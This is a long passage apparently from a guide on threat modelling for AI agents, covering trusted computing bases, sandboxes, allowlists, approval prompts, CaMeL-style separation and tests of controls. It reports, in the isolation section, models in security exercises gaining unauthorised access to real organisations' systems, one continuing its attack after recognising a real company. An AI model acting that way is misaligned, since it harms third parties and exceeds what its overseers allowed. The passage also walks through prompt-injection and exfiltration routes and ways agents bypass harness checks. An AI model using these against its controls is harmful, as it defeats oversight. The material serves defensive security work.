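The most direct measurement comes from Aviv and colleagues, who used MAESTRO to compile their 48 threats. They then ran STRIDE-GPT, a tool in which a language model writes a STRIDE analysis, once for each of five deployment designs. A second model judged whether the resulting 124 rows covered each of the 48 threats, and the researchers checked every proposed match by hand. The rows covered 32 threats (67%), 13 of them only partially. Two outside annotators reviewed the other 16 and, after resolving one disagreement, judged all of them valid and distinct. Coverage was worst for accountability, where the tool missed four of seven threats, and best for spoofed authority, where it missed one of nine.

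None of the 124 rows contained a threat that the researchers had overlooked. The tool's list and their own could still have the same gaps, because they had given the tool the same descriptions of the protocol's life cycle and security properties that they had used themselves. They acknowledge this, and also that one run per design cannot show how much the results vary. The experiment tested one model's use of STRIDE, so a skilled person might do better.

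In a separate test, eight raters reproduced the original severity band in 111 of 120 ratings. The researchers had already written down the threats, so this is evidence that people can agree on how serious a threat is, but not that they would find the same threats.

Teams of people miss threats too. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, the STRIDE team found four of the correct threats marked H (apparently for high priority), and the eSTRIDE team found the same four and four more. With one team per method, the difference may have come from the people rather than the method. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) compared working through a system element by element with working through its interactions. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) reviews such experiments and reports no significant difference between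 the variants in productivity or precision, neither of which measures the share of threats that a team misses.

Lists written by language models can also change from one run to the next. The security company Snyk had models scan the same code five times for *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026). Of the 158 distinct flaws that matched findings from Snyk's own scanner, 134 (85%) appeared in all five runs. Of 161 other reports, only 22 (14%) did, and about half appeared in just one run. The test covered flaws in code rather than threats to a design, but the result is a reason to run a model several times and to check entries that appear only once before accepting or discarding them.

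Sorting threats into categories is a separate skill from finding them. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) tested five models, all now dated, on assigning 5G network threats to STRIDE categories. The best model was 72% accurate.

Researchers often have no correct list of threats to compare against. *PriMod4AI* (2026), which presents a tool for identifying privacy threats, measured agreement between two models because no expert-labelled list of the newer threats existed. But two models can agree because both missed the same threat, and *ThreatForest* (2026) gives a similar warning about using models to grade other models' output. GitLab uses an agent to draft its threat models but requires two human reviews. The product team removes false alarms and adds threats the agent missed, then security specialists review the result. GitLab also warns that smaller models give noticeably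 weaker coverage.

### When to stop looking

Comparing threat lists cannot prove that any of them is complete, because they may all omit the same threat. GitLab tells its teams that a threat model is "never really done" and that they should concentrate on likely and damaging threats. But a maker who wants to release a version has to stop adding threats at some point, and three rules give a workable stopping point.

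One rule is that every input must have a trust level. Magpie's maintainers list twelve kinds of input, who controls each, and which components read it. If the assistant's makers did the same, they would have to ask who controls the text in their private repository. Some of it comes from outsiders, in merged patches and third-party libraries, so hostile text can reach the model through the repository as well as the mailbox.

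The makers should also examine every trust boundary and write down either a threat or the reason they found none. *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* has useful questions for each boundary, such as whether the software verifies the caller's identity, checks its permissions and validates the input. At the boundary between the assistant's shell and the network, the makers would have to consider every program that can send data, not just the mail tool.

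Finally, every past security flaw should match an entry in the threat model. Magpie's maintainers checked this using about 40 items from their project's history. A new project has no such history, but it can use flaws found in similar software.

One objection to these rules is that a team could mark every input as untrusted and every boundary as examined without making its software any safer. Magpie's statement of coverage shows how a rule can miss its purpose. The maintainers report that every adapter reads at least one of the twelve listed kinds of input, which would still be true if an adapter also read a kind not on the list. They need to check that everything an adapter reads is on the list. Automation makes the problem worse, since GitLab's agent can both write a threat model and score it against a 22-point checklist.

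The makers should have to write a threat or a reason for each boundary, because a ticked box gives a reviewer nothing to check. If a specific entry is wrong, somebody else can show that it is. For example, a reviewer can search the assistant's code for everything it reads and find an input that the makers left out.

The makers also don't need to list every possible attack, because the guarantee covers anyone with the stated capabilities. A new way of wording a malicious email, for example, needs no new entry. An unlisted route out of the maintainer's machine is much more serious, because a single one makes the guarantee false. The makers should therefore spend most of their effort finding the ways data can leave.

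## Writing down what is trusted

A guarantee that a private file stays on the maintainer's machine holds only if certain components work correctly. The trusted computing base of a guarantee is the set of components whose failure could break it. Calling a component trusted means only that the guarantee depends on it, not that the component is reliable.

To find the trusted base, the makers suppose that each component in turn is the only one to fail, and ask whether an attacker with the stated capabilities could then cause a violation. If so, that component belongs in the base.

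What must be trusted depends on the control. The makers of the hypothetical maintainers' assistant have not built theirs yet, but they plan to run the model's shell commands in a sandbox without network access. Only the harness, which runs outside the sandbox, will make outside connections, and only to the mailbox, the private repository and the model's provider. The maintainer will have to approve each message before the assistant can send it.

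### What the assistant depends on

The operating system belongs in the trusted base because it enforces the sandbox. If a flaw in the operating system lets a confined program open a connection, a hostile email can cause a leak even if the agent's makers have made no mistakes. The sandbox software belongs in the base for the same reason, and so does the harness, which holds the passwords and can contact the outside world.

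Configuration is easier to overlook because it isn't a program, but one changed line could restore the sandbox's network access. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines the trusted base as something the attacker cannot influence, which suggests also asking whether the attacker can influence each item on the list. In a past version of Apache Magpie, the agent could edit the policy file of a component that runs a fixed set of operations outside the sandbox. That component now performs write operations only if the policy matches, byte for byte, a copy that the user has put where the agent cannot write.

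The model's provider does not belong in this trusted base. The guarantee exempts text that the assistant sends to the provider and already allows for a model that produces any output at all, so a dishonest provider gains no new way to break it. The provider could still publish every file it receives, which users would rightly consider a leak. Apache Magpie's maintainers list providers as trusted with whatever data an adopter approves for them, and tell adopters to have a contract covering where each provider keeps that data.

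The maintainer belongs in the trusted base because, if an attacker steers the model into writing an email that contains a private file, only the maintainer's refusal stops it from going out. The model must stay out of the base because the makers have already conceded that an attacker can control its output.

Imagining one failure at a time misses components that back each other up. If the makers put a firewall behind the sandbox, neither would break the guarantee by failing alone, so someone applying the test literally would list neither as trusted. The makers should record the pair instead and check that no single fault can disable both. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) criticises current governance software on similar grounds. In Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, for example, the policy engine and the agents share one process, so anyone who takes over that process also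 controls the policy.

### When the model enforces the property

The makers could instead train or instruct the model never to send private files. The model would then enforce the property, and the trusted base would be what Christodorescu and colleagues call probabilistic. They contrast it with the no-execute bit, a hardware feature that marks a region of memory as data so that the processor never runs it as code. Engineers can build defences on that bit because it works every time.

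If a model refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker can look for the 1% it allows. Engineers can formally verify some properties of ordinary software, but nobody can prove that a language model will always follow a policy. Attackers can also use optimisation methods to find inputs that look harmless but cause a violation. Christodorescu and colleagues think it may be impossible to build provable defences on top of such a model.

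Fixes are harder to verify in a model than in ordinary software, even if bugs make every trusted base probabilistic. When an input defeats a sandbox, the developers can fix the flaw, rerun the input and expect the same result each time. With a model, the same attack may fail in ten tests and succeed in the eleventh, and training against one wording does not establish how the model will respond to another.

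A model can become part of the trusted base without anyone intending it. Apache Magpie's maintainers claim that an installation from a pinned version tag stops if the tag has moved to different code. For the framework itself, no code enforces this check, and the agent performs it by following written instructions. The maintainers also claim that a project's custom settings cannot weaken the safety rules, but the model applies that restriction as it interprets the settings. They rate a violation of either claim as high severity. Both claims depend on the model following its instructions, which the maintainers say they do not guarantee. Until code performs the checks, both claims would be better presented as aims.

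### Designs that leave the model out

Several research designs treat the model as untrusted. In CaMeL and FIDES, which Christodorescu and colleagues discuss, the model first writes a program to carry out the user's request. Ordinary analysis software can then examine how data would flow through the program. This works only if the tools have clear meanings, such as sending a given file to a given address. Browser agents mostly produce clicks and keystrokes, and nobody can write sensible rules about those, so ceLLMate applies its rules to the web requests that the clicks produce.

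*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents PunkGo, a system with a small core program, the kernel, that checks each of an agent's actions against a list of permitted targets and records it in a tamper-evident log. Zhang states four assumptions: the kernel is correct, the hardware works, the agent is untrusted, and nobody can find two inputs with the same cryptographic fingerprint. Zhang also excludes attackers with full administrator rights, who could stop the kernel and rebuild the log. This exclusion tells readers that the log would not settle a dispute with the machine's administrator.

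The assumption that the kernel is correct is reasonable in a research paper, and Zhang leaves machine-checked proof to future work. In a maker's guarantee, the kernel would be part of the control, so the maker would have to show that it works.

All these designs still need someone to decide what the agent may do. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a user who tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab. The right policy would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, but do nothing else in the user's account. No developer could write this policy in advance, because nobody knows the task until the user types it. If a model derives the policy from the request, perhaps with a stranger's text in its context, the trusted base includes the model again. The assistant's makers avoid the problem by applying one fixed rule to every task, which makes their assistant less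 flexible.

### Owners, checks and consequences

The parts of the trusted base that the maker does not control become trust assumptions. Each assumption needs an owner who can make it true, a way to check it, and a statement of what happens if it fails.

Apache Magpie's maintainers list five assumptions behind the threat model for their security skills. If one fails, the protection that relies on it no longer counts, and a re-audit is triggered. The table lists each assumption with its owner and the available evidence.

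| Assumption | Owner | Evidence that it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever reviews the agent's proposed fixes is competent and acts in good faith | The maintainer | A required review shows that someone approved the fix, not how carefully they read it |
| The runtime enforces the file sandbox, however the agent behaves | The harness vendor | Automated checks cover the settings that Magpie ships, not the vendor's code |
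| The private tracker controls who can read it | The adopting project | Magpie declines to work with a tracker that it detects as public |
| The sandbox keeps the agent out of the folder holding Magpie's credentials | The adopter | Automated checks cover the shipped settings, not local changes |
| The vulnerability-record services and public mail archives are authentic and uncompromised | Their operators | Verified encrypted connections confirm which server is answering |

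The assumption about the tracker has the best support. A project decides who can open its tracker, it can inspect the list of collaborators, and the software catches the worst mistake. The evidence about the mail archives is weaker than it looks, because a verified connection can still lead to a server that somebody has broken into.

The consequences also differ. A maintainer who approves fixes without reading them is in effect running the agent autonomously, which Magpie's maintainers exclude from their threat model. An adopter who lets the agent read the credentials folder accepts the resulting risk.

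Withdrawing only the affected protection is sensible, since a badly configured tracker has no bearing on whether the sandbox works. But somebody has to notice the failure before it can trigger a re-audit. If nobody does, users will keep relying on a guarantee that no longer applies to them.

### Isolation that did not hold

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that it had relied for months on the false assumption that its models had no internet access during some security exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the exercises, in which the models were supposed to attack fictional targets inside a sealed test environment built by an outside partner, Irregular. The models' instructions said that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies meant that they did. The models gained unauthorised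 access to the real systems of three organisations.

Neither company knew about the open connection until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything either.

The assumption of isolation was written down only as a statement to the model, and that statement did not close the connection. It also seems that no one was clearly responsible for the assumption, since the two companies misunderstood each other about it. Anthropic says that carefully validating every internet path before the exercises began would have helped to reveal the problem sooner.

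A month later, Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks its partners to verify the sandbox's isolation before every evaluation. It also wants prompts to state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as claims about the environment, which may be wrong.

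Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that its first search had missed. In July it had considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, but after further study it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way about signs that the internet was real, and had been reckless. It still believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

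The models responded differently to those signs. One stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, while another recognised a real company and carried on. A closed connection would have stopped them all, whatever they concluded, which is a good reason to keep a model's judgement out of the trusted base.

### Whether people read what they approve

Many agent threat models assume that a person reads each request before approving it. The most direct test of this assumption comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that its coding agent would stop asking many users for approval and let an automatic classifier judge each action instead. It published its evidence against human review to support the change.

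Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. They could do so without being careless, since most prompts probably concern harmless commands. The same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, though they may do so because they dislike the approach rather than because they think it is dangerous.

In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

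The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. The result is a poor estimate of how often maintainers would approve a dangerous command. The artificial conditions explain the fall over the session less easily, since they were the same for everyone from the start.

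Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused only six of the commands it allowed, so using both together would have stopped 943 and let 110 through. The classifier was much better than the testers, but it is also probabilistic. In a separate test by Apollo Research, it still missed 7% of synthetic attacks after Anthropic had improved it. Anthropic says the mode does not eliminate risk and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

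An independent survey also supports this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review, and 64% said they often did so for at least one type. The share was lowest for reading secrets and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for accessing the internet, outside services or connected tools (36%). An assistant that reads mail and can access private files needs careful review of these same outward connections.

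Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who knew of none (43%). This association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, but they do not claim that knowing about the problems caused the behaviour. Their figures are self-reported and come from volunteers, not a representative sample.

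The survey also found that developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line records of changes) less often approved four sensitive types of action without close review. Approval may work better when the person has something concrete to check.

Frequent prompts also lead people to get rid of them. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users tired of prompts can either set up a sandbox, which takes maintenance, or turn off all permission prompts, which is unsafe in most situations. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions.

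A supplier can also remove prompts. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans. If a maker had assumed that its users would see a prompt for every action, that assumption could have become false for many of them without any change to the maker's own code. Claude Code still applies explicit permission rules before the classifier, so a maker that needs a prompt for a particular action should ship a rule that requires one.

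Apache Magpie's claim that every change waits for explicit confirmation can hold even if a maintainer confirms everything, so this evidence doesn't contradict it. But the evidence does suggest that confirmation gives less protection the more often an agent asks for it. This matters because the maintainers call the human reviewer the "final defence" against subtle agent errors.

The assistant's makers therefore decide not to depend on approval. They remove the tool for sending mail and give the harness read-only access to the mailbox. Suggested replies will appear only on the maintainer's screen, and the maintainer can copy useful ones into a mail program. Saving them as drafts in the mailbox would break the guarantee, because it would send any private text in them to the mail host, which is not exempt.

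### Who carries the risk

Assumptions in a threat model can let makers shift risk to users. Apache Magpie's maintainers give operators and adopting projects eight duties, including limiting the scope of access tokens and reading every proposed change. A cynical maker could write such a list to put the blame for every leak on others.

The assistant's new design also shifts some risk to the maintainer, who might send a private passage to a stranger by copying a suggested reply without reading it closely. The guarantee would still hold, because the assistant sent nothing, but the text would have leaked.

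Developers have to make some assumptions. A volunteer project cannot patch its users' laptops or supervise the company that hosts the model. If it had to be responsible for both, it could not guarantee anything, and its users would face the same risks without a list of them.

An assumption is reasonable if its owner can make it true in ordinary use and can tell when it stops being true. It is reasonable to assume that a project controls access to its own tracker, but not that a maintainer reads the fiftieth prompt as carefully as the first, because attention declines as prompts repeat in ordinary use.

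If the software could easily check an assumption, its makers have little excuse for leaving the check to users. Magpie's maintainers do not support turning prompts off while running skills that make changes, but nothing detects when a user does so. They also promise that their tools send no telemetry, so they cannot monitor this remotely. The software could read the setting locally and refuse to start, which would not require telemetry. Such a check may be difficult to build for a framework that runs in many harnesses, but the assistant runs in only one.

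Its makers settle on four assumptions:

| Assumption (A) | Owner | Check | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operating system blocks network connections from inside the sandbox | Its supplier, and the maintainer who installs updates | At start-up, the harness tries to connect out from inside the sandbox | The harness refuses to run commands |
| The settings are those shipped with the version | The maintainer | The harness compares them at start-up | The harness warns that the guarantee does not apply |
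| Only people entitled to read the private repository can open it | The project | The harness asks the hosting site whether the repository is private | The harness stops before the assistant reads or saves anything |
| The provider's address leads to the provider | The provider, and the maintainer's system for verifying certificates | The harness verifies the encrypted connection | The harness closes the connection |

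The start-up test would detect a missing sandbox but not a subtle flaw in one, so the first assumption still requires trusting the operating system. The makers list two risks as disclaimed properties: what the provider does with the files it receives, and what happens to a suggested reply once the maintainer has copied it.

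## Showing that the control exists in the release

A maker can call a control implemented if it is in the build that users install, runs in the supported configuration, covers every path to the protected action, and cannot be altered by the attacker. A control must meet all four conditions to support a guarantee.

A threat model can describe different code from what users install. Apache Magpie's threat model describes the main branch at version 0.9.0.dev, but the project's last release is 0.1.0. The maintainers suggest either the signed release or a pinned marketplace version for users who care where their copy came from. Those who pick the signed release may be running code that the threat model doesn't describe. Software makers should therefore look for the control in the finished package rather than in the source tree.

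Some controls also depend on configuration. Magpie's agent-guard, which checks certain shell commands, does nothing until the user installs its hook. Most of the project's claims also depend on a secure setup, which the maintainers require for the security skills but only recommend for the others. They state these conditions, without which the threat model would overstate the protection for users who had never switched the controls on.

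### Complete mediation

Complete mediation, which Saltzer and Schroeder described in 1975, means that every access to a protected object passes through the check that governs it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) adds that this principle holds for an agent only if the agent has no way to act that avoids the check. For example, checking the tool that reads a mailbox achieves little if the agent can also delete or send messages without that tool.

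Security engineers call a component that enforces such a check a reference monitor. Anderson's 1972 criteria require that nobody can bypass it, that nobody can tamper with it, and that its correctness can be verified. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Ring-0 by Default* that rules written in a prompt meet none of the three. They also tested the harnesses of the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. In some runs they replaced the model with a script to find out what each harness blocks regardless of the model's output.

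Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project folder, even in a mode that skips approvals. In the same mode, a shell command could write there in all three products. When a real model chose the actions, Gemini CLI's agent wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write. The built-in fetch tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI check which host they contact, but a shell command reached an internal host in all three products.

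A maker who tested only the file tool would conclude that the control worked. It is safer to start from the protected action, such as opening a connection, and list everything in the build that can perform it. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a gateway for agents' tool calls, withdraws an earlier claim of "123 paths, 100% mediated". A later count found that the test program could reach 59 paths from the agent to the system, of which the gateway mediated 43. The paper discloses six system-call paths with no gate and now claims complete mediation only for two named groups of functions, which is more useful because readers can check it.

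*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) describes a design that makes such checking easier. Its specification lists ten points at which the software records where data came from or decides whether to act on it. It also names operations that these points don't cover, such as changes to a browser plugin's stored data. The software treats data of unknown origin as untrusted and denies any kind of action that is not on the list, so leaving one off causes an inconvenience instead of a leak.

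### Checks inside the agent's own process

A check can cover every path and still fail if the attacker can change it. If the check is in a software library that the agent loads into its own process, an attacker who gets the agent to run code there can replace the checking function with one that always approves, or open a connection without calling the check. Agent Assembly's *Threat model* (2026), written for a system that governs agents, concludes that any guarantee anchored in such a library "is not a guarantee".

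Agent Assembly keeps its library as a fast first layer, which can still catch honest mistakes. A separate process then repeats the scan on every event. It does not accept markers of earlier checks by the library, because a compromised agent could forge them. *Causality Laundering* (2026) likewise puts its checks in a separate process, which acts as the only proxy between the model and the tool server. This satisfies complete mediation in the deployment the paper assumes, but the assumption would fail if a user also gave the agent a shell that bypassed the proxy.

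The attacker must not be able to change the settings either. Li and colleagues found that all three coding agents they tested could write to their own settings files in the mode that skips approvals, but they did not test whether the changes would take effect. Apache Magpie's maintainers warn that a shell command can change a policy file inside the repository, even if the harness blocks its own editing tools from doing so. The makers of the hypothetical maintainers' assistant therefore keep the harness and its settings outside the folders that sandboxed commands can write to.

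### A sandbox

Suppose a hostile email causes the assistant to run a script that posts a private file to a server. The harness starts the script inside the sandbox. To open a connection, the script must make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Processes in this sandbox may not use the network, so the kernel returns an error. The script can't get around this by starting another program, because that program runs under the same restrictions.

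A sandbox can guarantee, at most, that no program inside it can read, write or connect beyond the places its rules allow. This holds for any command the model produces, if the kernel and the sandbox software work. It does not limit the damage inside those places, so a steered agent could still delete every file in its working folder. It also doesn't cover programs that run outside the sandbox. In their claim about code running in the sandbox, Magpie's maintainers exclude any command that the operator approves to run outside it.

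*AgentBouncer* (2026) presents a more flexible sandbox that intercepts system calls before the kernel executes them. The sandbox uses a fixed profile to decide some requests and passes the rest to a language model, which judges whether each is necessary and safe. If either denies a request, the request never takes effect. But a maker could guarantee only the fixed profile's denials, because an attacker might get the model to allow a request it should deny.

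### A network allowlist

Many agents need some network access, so their makers list the hosts that programs may contact. A proxy outside the sandbox checks each request's destination against the list and makes or refuses the connection. The sandbox has to block every other route to the network, or a program can bypass the proxy and connect directly, as it can with Magpie's egress gateway.

Agent Assembly checks its allowlist at a central gateway and again at a proxy. If an agent bypasses both, probes in the kernel can still record what it sends. These records would help an investigator but would not support a guarantee, because the data has already left by the time anyone reads them.

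An allowlist can support the property that no program connects to an unlisted host, but even that requires care. Many websites share the servers of a content delivery network, so a program can name an allowed site in the outer part of a request while asking the shared server for a different one. This is called domain fronting, and Magpie's maintainers disclaim protection against it. Looking up a host's address can also leak data, since a program can encode part of a file in the name it looks up and an attacker can run the server that answers.

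An allowlist does not control what a program sends to a listed host. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits SMTP, the protocol for sending mail. An injected prompt can make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible email without breaking any network rule.

### An approval prompt

With an approval prompt, the harness is supposed to hold an action, show it to a person and run it only if the person agrees. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, turned this expectation into four conditions:

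- no action that needs approval runs while the decision is pending;
- a rejected action never runs;
- an action runs at most once, even if the agent pauses and resumes;
- nothing more happens after the user sees that a run has been cancelled or has timed out.

Khan tested six open-source agent frameworks with small programs that needed no language model. Five of the frameworks can ask a person for approval before an action. In all five, if the agent started two actions in the same step, the approval prompt paused one branch while the other continued. An email in the second branch could go out while the person was still deciding, so a rejection would come too late to stop it. The developers had not formally promised that the prompt would pause both branches, and Khan describes this as a mismatch between what operators expect and what the software does.

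The conditions that expose the flaw do not arise in every task. Models produced plans of this shape up to 14% of the time, depending on the model and the task. When Khan ran live models in unmodified frameworks, actions escaped in 215 of 1,200 runs. In more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and the flaw did not appear, but injected text could reliably trigger it. A maker who tried the prompt only in ordinary use might therefore never notice the problem.

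Khan's repair is a separate program that holds every action until the decision arrives. It works only if every action goes through it, so it too depends on complete mediation. A correctly built approval prompt can support the property that no action of a listed type takes effect until a person approves it, but it cannot support a promise to block all harmful actions, because people approve dangerous commands.

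### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, is meant to prevent untrusted text from determining the agent's actions. Its planner model receives the user's request but no outside content, while a separate, quarantined model processes outside content but has no tools.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent has to find Bob's address in a chat channel and tell him about a meeting. The planner writes a short program that reads the channel, asks the quarantined model to extract the address and sends the message. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and labels every value with its source and who may read it. A hostile message in the channel cannot add a step to the program, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address as Bob's. Just before sending the message, the interpreter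 checks the address's label against a policy. If the policy requires a trusted recipient, the interpreter refuses to send the message.

The refusal blocks the attack, but it also blocks the legitimate version of the task, because Bob's real address came from the same untrusted channel.

On its own, the separation provides at most control-flow integrity, which means that the agent can make only the tool calls in a plan written from trusted information. Policies on the data also block calls with forbidden arguments. Outside content can still decide which of the planned branches the program takes. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, also report that the current interpreter departs from the design, because it can leave a value labelled as trusted even though the value depends on an untrusted condition. A maker who ships this interpreter could not rely on the design's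 guarantee in those cases.

Separation reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures happened because the planner writes its program before seeing any data, and some tasks turn out to need a step that the program lacks. The reduction may keep shrinking as models get better at planning.

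These tests used no data policies, which can block more tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues ran 97 tasks under CaMeL's policies, with no attack present and a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL completed 49. Of the other 48, the policies rejected the plan in at least 17, and in 22 the plan passed but did not do what the user wanted. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the plan before any tool runs, so it can reject a bad plan earlier and ask for another. It can fully express 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies as such checks. Most of the rest depend on facts known only at run time, such as who can currently read a shared file.

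A guarantee for one agent may not hold for a product that contains several. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. A hostile entry in the applicant database contained an instruction to send the data to an outside address as well. The first two agents treated the entry as data. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its instructions to the third agent, which treated everything in those instructions as a user's request and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. A revised version sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. It lowered the completion rate in the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 points on average.

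The assistant's makers decide against this design for their first version. What the assistant needs to search for often depends on what a bug report says, so they expect a plan written in advance to miss too many cases.

### Training and classifiers

Makers can also train a model to ignore injected instructions, or add a classifier that flags suspicious text and actions. Both lower the success rate of attacks without making success impossible.

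There is a good case for counting them as controls. They can judge situations that nobody can write a rule for, and they may prevent more harm than a strict restriction that users switch off because it gets in their way. In one of the benchmarks that Peters-Gill and colleagues used, GPT-5.5 resisted every injection even without CaMeL. Leaving such a protection out of a threat model would mislead users about the product.

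The objection is that an attacker chooses the input. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the attacks in the benchmark, not immunity to stronger ones. A classifier can also depend on text that the attacker influences. According to Li and colleagues, the reviewer models in Claude Code and Codex CLI both read the text of the proposed action, and Codex CLI's reviewer also reads the agent's own justification for it. This is a weakness in the design, but the researchers did not try to fool either reviewer with crafted text.

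OpenAI sensibly tells companies to use review models to flag ambiguous actions, but never as the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically. Training and classifiers belong in the threat model, where they can support measured claims, such as that a named version blocked a stated share of a stated set of attacks. One successful attack would contradict a guarantee, but not a measured claim.

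### Failing open and failing closed

Any control can crash, time out or lose its settings. It fails closed if the protected action then stops, and fails open if the action goes ahead unchecked.

In Apache Magpie, components differ, and claim C-E5 records how:

| Component | What happens on an error |
|---|---|
| vetted-ops, which runs a fixed set of operations outside the sandbox | Fails closed |
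| sandbox-lint, which checks the shipped sandbox settings | Fails closed |
| The checker that decides which models may see private mail | Fails closed |
| agent-guard, which checks certain shell commands | Fails open |
| The container gateway's network restriction, in its default mode | Fails open with a warning |

Users can switch the container gateway to `require` mode, which fails closed. The maintainers consider C-E5 violated only if a component that should fail closed lets something through when an error occurs. If agent-guard crashes and a command runs unchecked, agent-guard has behaved as C-E5 describes.

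Failing open is defensible for agent-guard because its maintainers present it as a policy check, not as containment. If it failed closed, a bug in the guard could stop the agent from running any shell command. But an attacker who steers the agent can make it write any command text, so if some text crashes the guard, the attacker can use that text to bypass it. A maker should not base a guarantee on a control that fails open unless the attacker has no way to cause the error.

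Failing closed makes the software less available. Li and colleagues tested the reviewers in Claude Code and Codex CLI with five kinds of failure, including empty replies and dropped connections. Both products blocked the action every time, but only after one to three minutes of retries. Someone who can trigger such errors can stop the agent's work. The assistant's makers accept this risk, since they do not guarantee availability. If the harness cannot read its list of allowed hosts, it makes no connections.

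One of their earlier decisions, to have the harness only warn about changed settings, fails open. This is acceptable because a hostile email cannot change the settings, and the maintainer who changed them will see the warning.

### What the assistant's allowlist supports

The developers have now built the sandbox they planned. Every outside connection goes through one function in the harness, which permits only connections to the mail host, the repository host, the model provider and the DNS server that resolves their addresses. While listing other ways to open a connection, the developers find one in the display of suggested replies. If the display loaded images, the model could write an image URL containing private text, and the display would send that text to any server the attacker chose. The developers therefore show replies as plain text.

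This control supports the claim that hostile mail cannot make the assistant connect to an unlisted host, but not the claim that private files cannot leak. For example, an email could tell the assistant to save a private file as a bug report in a public repository on the same hosting site. The harness would connect to a listed host, so the allowlist would work as specified, but anyone could read the file. Mailbox searches can also leak private files, because the mail host receives any text that the model copies from a file into a search.

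The makers could close the first route by fixing the repository's name in the harness, as Magpie's maintainers do by letting vetted-ops take the repository only from its policy. They could close the second by removing the search function. They have built neither restriction yet, and they would still have to look for further routes. For now, they record the two claims separately:

| Field | Narrow claim | Wide claim |
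|---|---|---|
| Property (P) | Incoming mail cannot cause the assistant to connect to an unlisted host | Incoming mail cannot cause the assistant to send text copied or encoded from a private repository file anywhere except that repository or the model's provider |
| Control (C) | The sandbox blocks all network access, and the harness connects only to the four listed hosts | The same, plus limits on what the assistant can send to the listed hosts, which do not exist yet |
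| If the control fails | The harness makes no connections | Undecided |
| Symptom of a violation | The assistant connects to any other host | Copied or encoded text from a private file arrives anywhere else |
| Test | | |

The attackers, entry point and assumptions are the same for both claims. The makers also list the allowlist under disclaimed properties as a "false friend", meaning a feature that appears to provide a security guarantee but does not.

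## Tests that can show a guarantee false

A test supports a guarantee only if it would fail when the guarantee is false, and many security tests don't meet this condition. Suppose a developer tells an agent to contact a forbidden host, the agent replies that it can't, and the developer records a pass. The agent could have given the same reply with a broken allowlist, either because the model declined to try or because the test machine had no network connection.

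### Building a test for the allowlist

To test their narrow claim that incoming mail cannot cause the assistant to connect to an unlisted host, the makers of the hypothetical maintainers' assistant attempt the forbidden connection and watch for it from outside the agent. They then switch the control off and check that the same attempt succeeds.

To try to show the guarantee false, testers replace the language model with a script that issues hostile tool calls. The guarantee already assumes that an attacker can make the model produce any output, and a real model might refuse to issue the calls, which could leave a broken control undetected.

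Testers use the test network's router, which is a separate machine, to check whether a connection got through. The harness's own log isn't good enough, because a bug that lets a connection through might also keep it out of the log.

Repeating the test with the control switched off shows whether the test can detect a failure. If the router still records no forbidden connection, the attempt fails even without the control, so the earlier pass is not evidence that the control works.

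```
cases:
  direct       the harness requests a page from an unlisted host
               control off: remove the host check
  redirect     a listed host replies that the page has moved
               to an unlisted host
               control off: check only the first address
  subprocess   a shell command starts a program, which starts another,
               which tries to connect to an unlisted host
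               control off: run the command outside the sandbox
  crash        the host check crashes while a request
               to an unlisted host is waiting
               control off: allow the request after an error

for each case:
    install the release build, with a script in place of the model
    run the case
    FAIL if the router saw a connection to an unlisted host

    install a copy with the control off
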